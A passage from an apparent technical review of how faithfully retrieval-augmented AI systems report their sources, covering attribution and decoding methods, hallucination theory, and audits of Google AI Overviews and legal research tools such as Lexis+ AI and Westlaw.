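Bouke applies the same divergence to finished answers. The method compares a sentence's probability with and without the documents, and also removes each passage in turn. If removing a passage makes a sentence much less probable, that passage is its likely source. A classifier trained on these measurements ranked an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one 77% of the time. The models used to measure the probabilities had not written the answers, so the method shows how closely a sentence depends on a passage but gives only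 indirect evidence of how the original model produced the sentence.

Hu and colleagues traced each part of an answer back through the model's layers to the text that contributed to it. Unsupported parts drew more on what the model had already written and less on the document. They attribute this to the model producing a factual phrase as if it were a connecting one, continuing its own sentence without going back to the source. This could happen even if the model had no conflicting memory. It would help explain why errors clustered towards the end of summaries in the multi-document tests by Belem and colleagues, since by then a model has more of its own text to continue from.

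### Citations added after the answer

Many systems link each statement to a document, and a reader may assume that the statement came from that document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested whether a model might instead form an answer first and then look for a document that matches it.

In one experiment, researchers gave Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and it cited passages for short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers then added one of these phrases to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase contained no information about penguins, so citing the altered passage would suggest that the model was only matching words.

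When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the doctored passage 12% of the time if the passage was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations may be rationalisations after the fact. Their test does not support such a general rate, because it measures how often the model cites passages containing text planted to attract a citation. Ordinary passages contain no such text, and the model may have actually used a relevant passage that it cited. The setup also encouraged the model to add citations late, since the developer's recommended procedure has it write an answer without citations before writing one with them.

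Even so, links would give readers less assurance if models chose citations by matching words. A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a passage about the city's nightlife. In a vetted collection, the link would lead to an approved document that does not support the claim. If the cited document does happen to support the claim, the answer counts as faithful and the reader loses nothing, but the agreement is partly luck.

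### What the theory proves

Some theoretical work suggests that hallucination is unavoidable. If that applied to writing from a supplied text, restricting retrieval to vetted sources could not fully prevent unfaithful synthesis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on the errors of a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text.

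They relate writing to the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. A base model can serve as a judge, accepting any response to which it gives a high enough probability. If it judges badly, it must also write errors. For prompts c with valid responses V<sub>c</sub> and erroneous responses E<sub>c</sub>,

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − max<sub>c</sub>|V<sub>c</sub>| / min<sub>c</sub>|E<sub>c</sub>| − δ.

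Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is its error rate when judging an even mix of valid responses and random errors. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is usually small for a base model.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of responses and δ is zero, it must write errors at least 0.20 − 2/364, or 19%, of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier result for such patternless facts. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

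The theorem allows any prompt, including one that contains retrieved documents, and any definition of error, including an unsupported claim. It therefore formally covers RAG, but it may not imply any errors there. If the document gives the birthday, the model should easily tell the right date from the wrong ones. At a misjudgment rate of 0.1%, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.002 − 0.0055, which is negative, so the theorem does not prove that a model must misreport a document that contains the answer. It implies errors only where the model struggles to tell faithful statements from unfaithful ones, as it might with a dense contract.

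Kalai and colleagues also argue that a system can avoid hallucinating. A program with a fixed table of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to every other question and never make anything up.

Their second argument concerns incentives. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing pays only if

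p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues point out that tests still reward guessing when a model has retrieval, because a search may not settle the question. This could help explain why models guess when a vetted collection lacks the answer. It explains less about why they misreport an answer that the collection contains. The analysis also shows what tests reward but does not measure how much models have changed in response.

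One of their examples does involve misreporting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the evidence it needed. DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly from the same text because it spelled the word out before answering.

### Changing how the model writes

Adding an instruction is the easiest change an operator can make. Mohammadi added one sentence and kept the reference material the same, which almost eliminated unsupported claims about missing information, although some overstatement remained. In the tests with Balzac's novels, the instruction also made ChatGPT-5-mini more faithful, but it led the model to refuse questions that the text answered.

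A more forceful method changes the probabilities from which the model picks each word. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the model makes two predictions for every token, one with the document c and one without it. The method then favours words that the document made more likely:

p(y<sub>t</sub>) = softmax[(1 + α) logit(y<sub>t</sub> | c, x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) − α logit(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>)].

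In the formula, x is the question and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the answer so far. A logit is a word's raw score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. α controls the strength of the correction, and when it is zero the model writes as usual. The formula in effect multiplies each word's probability by a factor that shows how much the document raised that probability.

In the paper's example, the question is how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model answers "Two" because its training data is out of date. Suppose the model had only two words to choose from, with these probabilities.

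| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 90% | 10% |
| With the document | 60% | 40% |
| After correction (α = 1) | 20% | 80% |

For "Two", the corrected weight is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, and for "Three" it is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 20% for "Two" and 80% for "Three". The document alone had raised the probability of "Three", the right answer, from 10% to only 40%, so the model still favored "Two" before the correction.

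The same arithmetic can magnify a mistake. Suppose a wrong name appears in the document, and this raises its probability from 1% to 5% while the right name's probability falls from 99% to 95%. With α at 1, the wrong name's probability rises to 22%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions paired with ordinary passages and on the same kind of questions paired with passages in which a random name had replaced the answer. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the passage.

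| Model | Altered passages, before | Altered, after | Ordinary passages, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B followed the altered passages almost four times as often, which is strong evidence that some of its errors arose during generation. But LLaMA and GPT-Neo had not been trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5, which had, gained only four points on the altered passages and lost three on ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its earlier training on the same questions. Current models also have extensive instruction training, so FLAN-T5's gain is probably the better guide to what an operator could expect.

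The second prediction increases computing time, at most to about double. The operator also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents a model from another developer may not have. This could rule out the method for many vendors of vetted systems.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, instead raise the scores of tokens that occur in the document. The simplest version adds the same bonus to all of them. A second version varies the bonus with D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document:

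bonus = δ<sub>min</sub> + (δ<sub>max</sub> − δ<sub>min</sub>) × D.

A third version gives more of this bonus to tokens that the model is attending to and that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

Three annotators rated outputs from the third version and from context-aware decoding on a scale from 1 to 5. The third version scored 4.31 for faithfulness and 4.18 for fluency, compared with 3.82 and 4.15 for context-aware decoding. The gain over ordinary writing is unclear, because the main comparisons include only other correction methods. The third version took 10.4 seconds per news summary, compared with 1.4 for the simplest version.

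The results of context-aware decoding depend heavily on whether the document agrees with what the model learned in training. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B with AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts its own strength.

| Method | Document agrees with memory | Document conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting (third version) | 73.4% | 32.4% |

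An operator does not know in advance which questions will involve a conflict, and no method in the table does best on both kinds.

Favouring the document's words also does not ensure that a sentence keeps the document's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 21,196 kilometres and mentions an earlier estimate of 8,850. The model answered 8,850 with ordinary decoding. Both figures occur in the passage, so the simplest version of the method would favour both equally.

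On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the three versions scored between 34.7% and 37.1%, while context-aware decoding scored 39.5%. Giving individual words a bonus does not help a model relate one document to another.

### Training on altered facts

Training can make a model favor documents over its memory. The model needs training examples in which the document and its memory give different answers, since otherwise it could score well without using the document.

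In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 training examples from two public sets of questions with passages. A program finds the name, place, date or number that answers each question, replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same kind, and makes the replacement the correct answer. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and only "Kiyomori" counts as correct.

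The method produces some odd text, such as "Amritsar, Illinois". In another printed example, the target answer is Sri Lanka but the passage still names the Maldives. This may be a misprint, but an example like that would teach a model to contradict its source. All 200 examples sampled in the quality check passed, but the check covered only the set that does not include this example. Ju and colleagues present the examples as a training resource but do not measure how much a model improves from training on them.

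Nie and colleagues provide better evidence that training works. They raised a small model's faithfulness by more than 13 points without changing the passages it was given. But training can also replace one kind of error with another. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that training on more examples of answering made models answer more often without evidence, while training on more examples of declining made them refuse questions that the passage answered. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the evidence was present.

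A model that learns to follow its documents will also follow ones that are wrong. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o already adopted the document's wrong answer in 61% of the cases where its memory was right, and training on altered facts rewards that behaviour. Vetting therefore matters more as a model becomes more faithful to its documents, because its memory no longer corrects errors in the collection.

### Checking claims before release

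An operator can also have a verifier remove unsupported claims from an answer before the user sees it, without changing how the model writes. How well this works depends on how often the verifier misses unsupported claims and how often it removes supported ones.

In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the verifier HallOumi passed 76% of the supported statements and 9% of the unsupported ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported, the rate Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. HallOumi would pass about 677 of the 890 supported claims and 10 of the unsupported ones. Deleting the claims it rejected would reduce the unsupported share from 11% to 1.5%, but would also remove about 213 supported claims. An answer with 20 claims would lose about six, four of them supported.

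This is only an illustration, because those error rates are uncertain. A more accurate verifier would delete fewer good claims, but it usually costs more to run, as the language-model judge did in Bouke's tests.

Deleting claims can make an answer misleading even when every remaining claim has support. For example, the verifier might pass "the drug lowers blood pressure" and wrongly delete "but only in adults under 60". The operator could ask the model to rewrite the answer instead, but the new text would need checking too.

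### Quoting instead of writing

The most extreme remedy is for the system to show retrieved passages word for word, as a search engine does, with the model writing nothing of its own. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that only reproduces error-free text makes no errors. This is the only design for which the simple case for vetting nearly holds. If the system shows each passage whole, every statement in the output is also in the source, so the output can contain false statements only if the collection does.

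An exact quotation can still mislead if it is too short. The report on the Marl Bridge contains the phrase "the bridge was safe for cars", but a system that showed only that phrase would present the contractor's assurance as fact. Quoting the whole sentence would keep the contractor's name, though the system could still omit the sentence about the cracks.

Quotations can mislead even when each one is complete. A legal tool could show a paragraph from a dissenting opinion without indicating that the judge was in the minority. A news tool could take "A tram derailed on Sunday" and "The city closed the bridge on Monday" from two unrelated articles and place them one after the other, leading readers to think the derailment caused the closure. Vetting each article would not prevent this, because the false suggestion comes from combining the sentences.

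Verbatim output also lacks most of what people want from synthesis. Ju and colleagues similarly describe CoCoLex, a method that makes a model copy from its source, as limited to answers that already appear in the text. A lawyer who asked how the courts of three states treat the same contract clause would receive passages from each state and still have to work out the differences.

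## Audits of citations in AI search

Most AI search tools write new text and attach links to it. Outsiders cannot change a tool's model or the collection it searches, but they can send it many questions and compare the answers with the pages it cites. Tools that search the open web cite sources ranging from government agencies to Facebook posts, so auditors can also check whether claims that cite better sources are more faithful to them.

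### Early audits

Xu and colleagues cite an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), for finding high rates of unsupported claims. In 2025, the developers of SourceCheckup, an automated way of checking medical references, applied it to several models with web access. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

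The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify where an excerpt came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, Fortune (2025) reported. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to Government Technology.

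These errors concern finding and citing an article, because the tools did not have to summarise it. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. Such deals give a tool approved access to good sources but do not restrict it to them, so this finding is weak evidence about vetted collections.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu and colleagues checked individual claims on a much larger scale. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program collected the queries trending on Google in the United States and ran them in a fresh browser. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries.

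The program saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically eight per overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited, and assigned the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
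| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three labels as unsupported, which gives the 11.0% figure. The standard was fairly lenient. No cited page gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, and the one that mentioned 10:30 was about the 2025 ceremony. If Vague claims also counted as unsupported, the total would be 15.4%.

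Two annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. All 60 verdicts of Ambiguous, Incorrect or Omitted were right, so Grok probably raised few false alarms. The check is weaker evidence about missed errors, because it covered only 20 of almost 83,000 Clear verdicts. One of those 20 was too generous. If one in 20 of all Clear verdicts missed an unsupported claim, the total would rise by about four points. But the annotators may only have thought that the claim they disputed should be Vague, which would leave the total unchanged.

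### What could lower the 11%

The program did not read pages on social and video platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which made up 14% of the citations, so it may have missed support for some of these claims. About 60% of the Incorrect and Omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if the unread pages supported all of those claims.

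That minimum is too low, given their own labels. If a video supports a claim that another cited page contradicts, the claim moves from Incorrect to Ambiguous and still counts as unsupported. Only Omitted claims could become supported, and 61.8% of those 6,840 claims came from overviews with an unread page. If all the claims in that 61.8% were supported, about 6,590 claims, or 6.7%, would still be unsupported.

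Pages can also change between the search and the check. AI Overviews about the weather took figures from Google's live feeds, but the program often read the cited pages hours or days later, when the figures had changed. In the Climate category, which consists largely of weather queries, only 48% of claims counted as supported. But the category produced only 128 overviews, so if they were of average length, its failures account for less than one percentage point of the 11%. School closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Paywalls affected fewer than 1% of pages.

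### Why four in ten overviews had no unsupported claims

An overview contained 12.9 claims on average. If each claim had an 89.0% chance of being supported and errors occurred independently, the share of fully supported overviews would be

0.890<sup>12.9</sup> ≈ 22%.

In fact 41.9% were fully supported.

Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length. Having few claims raises a short overview's chance of being fully supported by more than having many claims lowers a long one's. Suppose half of all overviews had 5 claims and half had 21, for an average of 13. Then 56% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones would be fully supported, or 32% overall.

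Errors also cluster in particular overviews. If every overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, only one or two of the 7,491 overviews checked would have had support for fewer than half of their claims. The actual number was 205, including 64 with no supported claims. Very short overviews explain some of these, but probably not most. A system that misreads a query can get a whole answer wrong. Outdated weather pages would also make a whole answer look unsupported, so some of the clustering comes from the measurement.

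Unsupported claims cluster in the same answers, so estimating their rate from the share of answers that pass gives too low a figure if claims are assumed to be independent. Under that assumption, a pass rate of 41.9% would imply that 6.5% of claims were unsupported, but Xu and colleagues counted 11.0%. The earlier estimates from FACTS Grounding's pass rates rest on the same assumption and are probably too low, though they would have to be about eight times too low for the true rate to match the 11.0%.

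Even 41.9% may be too high, because some overviews that passed may have had an unsupported claim among their unchecked facts. In a sample of 100 overviews, Grok extracted 1,379 claims but missed 273 facts, so a typical overview probably contains about 16 facts.

### Source quality and support

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same search page. The cited pages also scored higher on two other rating-based measures, but there was no significant difference on a measure based on links between news sites.

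In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call source quality and claim fidelity "largely independent" and argue that better sources alone will not solve the problem. But they publish no correlation or other statistic for this finding. The nearest figure is a correlation across categories between how often Google shows an overview and how many of its claims have support (r = 0.31, p = 0.19), which does not involve source quality.

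The published results by category suggest, if anything, that the two are related. These are the five categories with the highest support and three with low support.

| Category | Average source score | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.737 | 94.8% |
| Politics | 0.737 | 93.7% |
| Science | 0.769 | 91.8% |
| Business and finance | 0.751 | 91.4% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 0.738 | 91.4% |
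| Technology | 0.629 | 89.4% |
| Jobs and education | 0.687 | 87.7% |
| Shopping | 0.619 | 85.9% |

The support figures for the bottom three categories exclude queries about live information, such as school closures. Of the 19 categories, the six with the best source scores include the table's top five and sports, where support was close to average. Xu and colleagues observe that support was higher on topics with plenty of authoritative text, and warn that relying more on user-generated content would lower it. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that source quality and support are independent.

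Better sources may not be why the claims were more faithful, because people ask different things about politics and shopping, and some questions are easier to answer faithfully whatever the source. The scores for the smaller categories are also uncertain. For example, only 112 of the Shopping references were scored.

### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench between 16 and 18 September 2026. HealthBench is an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should contain or avoid. The questions averaged 44 words, which is long for a search. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them.

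About 9% of the overviews cited nothing. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Many statements in the other overviews also had no link. Of 24,060 statements in total, the researchers could check 12,175 against a linked page, and another 20.8% made a factual claim without a link.

After correction for the verifier's errors, an estimated 56.7% of the checked statements had support. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages gave that advice.

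GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists and gave them 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Agnoli and colleagues then tested whether better-supported overviews were also more accurate and complete. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was .01 (95% confidence interval −.02 to .05). The correlation with accuracy alone was also .01. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%).

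Both measures contain errors, and errors weaken a correlation. Roughly,

observed ρ = true ρ × √(r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub>),

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each measure's variation that are not noise. If half the variation in both were noise, a true ρ of .10 would appear as .05, the top of the confidence interval. Noise could therefore hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. Among short questions the correlation was slightly higher, at .06.

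The researchers also scored the cited pages against the JAMA and HONcode criteria. The JAMA criteria, named after the medical journal, cover whether a page identifies a qualified author, gives references, discloses interests and shows a date. The HONcode criteria, as used here, cover whether a qualified person or institution stands behind the page and whether it presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's care. Overviews that cited pages with higher JAMA scores tended to be slightly worse answers (ρ = −.05), and those that cited pages with higher HONcode scores tended to be slightly better (ρ = .10). Each score explains at most 1% of the variation in the rankings (ρ²).

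Neither set of criteria measures whether a page's claims are true. A health blog can name its author and list its references but still give bad advice. Both correlations are with the quality of the answers, not their faithfulness. Agnoli and colleagues do not report whether statements were better supported in overviews with better sources.

They offer three possible explanations for why support and accuracy were unrelated. The web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so a faithful answer can still be wrong. Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it retrieves. Or the system may write an answer first and then look for pages that match it, which the experiments on after-the-fact citation suggest can happen.

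A better collection of sources should make the answers more accurate if the pages are at fault, but it might change the links more than the text if Gemini mostly answers from memory or adds links afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and say that finding out would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes an AI Overview that seems to have answered from memory. A data analyst in Toronto saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when he died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a *Daily Mail* article that contradicted it. A model whose training data ended before Hogan's death might well answer this way.

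The scoring may also explain part of the result, because overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which do not affect a support rate.

### Why the audits disagree

A third audit of AI Overviews produced a support rate between those of Xu and Agnoli. The *New York Times* commissioned it from Oumi, which makes the verifier HallOumi. The Decoder reported that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using queries from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers.

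*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives results for the 1,609 overviews from the second round that Oumi could assess. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi found support for 67% of the 4,876 claims.

Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small and the cited pages may have changed too, but the answers seem to have become more accurate and less faithful to their sources.

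Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. The first objection is a good reason not to treat these rates as typical of all searches. The second affects only the accuracy figures, because the support rate does not depend on the reference answers. Oumi sells tools for building verifiers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that verifiers are needed.

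| | Trending searches (Xu) | SimpleQA (Oumi) | Health questions (Agnoli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text checked | Every page cited in the overview | Linked passages only | Pages linked to that statement |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

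The subject of the questions does not explain the health audit's low support rate. Health had the highest support of any category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, though this figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues correctly suggest that their questions were harder, but difficulty seems to account for only a few percentage points. In their audit, support fell from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and was 49.9% for short questions.

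HallOumi's strictness explains more of the gap of about 42 points between the uncorrected 47.1% and Xu and colleagues' 89.0%. Correcting for it adds almost 10 points.

Much of the remaining gap may come from where the auditors looked for support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues required it to be on a page linked to the statement. A statement taken from one cited page but linked to another would therefore pass Xu's test but fail Agnoli's. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could fail.

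Checking a text against all of its sources, as Xu and colleagues did, makes sense for judging whether it is faithful to them. Agnoli and colleagues' test comes closer to showing what a reader would find by clicking the link.

The audits also treated unreadable pages differently. Agnoli and colleagues excluded 2,618 statements because none of the readable pages supported them and at least one linked page was unreadable. Xu and colleagues would have counted similar claims as unsupported. The health audit's uncorrected support rate would be 38.8% if all 2,618 statements lacked support and 56.5% if all had support. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each difference affects the results.

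### What a correlation cannot show about vetting

An operator could not use even a well-measured correlation between source quality and support to predict what would happen if a system could retrieve only from a vetted collection, partly because the question affects both. A question about a rare disease may lead to a medical journal that is hard to summarise, while a question about a film's release date may lead to a fan site that is easy to copy from.

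Suppose better sources raise the support rate by five points for both easy and hard questions, but the system cites those sources mostly for hard questions.

| | Good sources | Weak sources |
|---|---|---|
| Support on easy questions | 95% | 90% |
| Support on hard questions | 75% | 70% |
| Share of questions that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| Overall support | 79% | 86% |

Answers with good sources could look less faithful overall if those sources were more common for hard questions, even if they helped with every kind of question. If good sources were more common for easy questions, they would appear to help even if they made no difference.

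Google's filtering already favours credible sites, so the audits contain few answers based entirely on very poor sources. A weak correlation within this narrow range of source quality could understate how much vetting would improve a system that retrieves indiscriminately.

The pages an overview cites may also differ from the ones Gemini used. Webb notes that Google might give the model other parts of the cited pages, or additional sources that users never see. If so, the quality of the links is only a rough guide to the quality of the retrieved text. Vetting would change everything the model retrieves, including text it never cites.

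An audit of open-web answers also cannot show whether the model would decline or guess when a restricted collection lacked the answer. Testing that would require an experiment that changes only the collection. Outside auditors can't run one on AI Overviews because Google controls what the system retrieves and does not show them the full text that reaches the model.

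## Audits of research tools confined to professional collections

Unlike AI Overviews, some commercial tools search only a professional collection. Audits of these tools measure how often a system with vetted sources makes errors in practice. Most of the evidence comes from law, where publishers have spent decades building reliable databases and have promised that these databases would keep their tools from making things up.

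### The Stanford study of legal tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues tested three legal products in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's library of cases, statutes and commentary, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched comparable databases. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only a collection of practical guidance that more than 650 lawyer-editors create and maintain. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

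The test used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

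Three people with legal training graded the answers by hand. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply, such as *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. Incorrect and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth evaluator, who saw only the written criteria, agreed with the first three on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

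Hallucination in this sense differs from unfaithfulness. An answer that accurately reports an overruled decision counts as a hallucination. If the model adds a true statement from memory without a citation, the answer counts only as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
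| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which reproduces the study's chart. All three legal tools hallucinated less often. But GPT-4 had no documents and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably encouraged it to guess. The comparison suggests that a legal product with retrieval beats a general model without it. It does not show how much of the benefit came from vetting, because no tool in the study searched the open web.

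Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest and most carefully edited collection, and it gave incomplete answers far more often than the other tools. Magesh and colleagues attribute this to the collection's limited coverage. Its hallucination rate was low largely because it left so many questions unanswered. When it gave a complete answer, it hallucinated almost half the time, although that figure is based on only about 75 answers.

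Westlaw's answers may have looked worse partly because they were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. If errors were equally likely in every word and independent of one another, Lexis+ AI's 17% would rise at Westlaw's length to

1 − (1 − 0.17)<sup>350/219</sup> ≈ 26%.

Length would then explain about half of the gap between the two tools.

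### Authoritative sources that do not apply

The tools listed the documents they retrieved, though not the exact passages that reached the model. Magesh and colleagues could use these lists to compare each wrong answer with its likely sources, which the judge in the KAIST study of Korean legal questions could not do. They sorted the hallucinations by contributing cause, and each could have more than one.

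In some cases the search found the wrong material. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI made a subtler mistake when asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. It retrieved guidance on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. A lawyer would have identified negligence as the underlying issue before searching.

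In other answers, the source was on the right general subject but had no authority over the question. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in the tax court. The case was real and may have been sound. The researchers could not tell whether the excerpt given to the model failed to identify the court or the model ignored that information.

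Vetting cannot simply exclude such documents, because a ruling that carries no weight in Texas may bind courts in Ohio. A legal database also has to keep overruled decisions, since lawyers need them to follow how the law developed, and a decision overruled on one point may still be good law on another. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point.

Magesh and colleagues several times saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer, about when courts of equity may decide legal claims, included an exception that appeared only in a Missouri decision listed among the search results. Missouri's highest court had overruled that decision on the same issue. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations and suppressed any that carried a red flag. If so, the filter left the error in the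 answer but removed the citation and warning that would have helped readers catch it.

### Misread sources

The remaining errors occurred even though the tool had found a suitable source. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the company that ran the game, had announced, so the tool presented the company's claim as the court's finding. The tool also wrote that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing statute unconstitutional, but the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument.

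Clear wording in a source did not always prevent errors. One answer from Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" standard as current law in abortion cases and cited three articles from the tool's own collection. All three discussed the decision that had ended the standard, and one had "Overturning of Roe" in its title. According to another answer, people could sue the federal government for certain wrongs by its officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests. The cited article stated that this was not required.

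Outright fabrication was less common, but Westlaw's tool, for example, described a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. It seems to have taken the idea from a 1996 court decision in its search results and attributed it to the rules.

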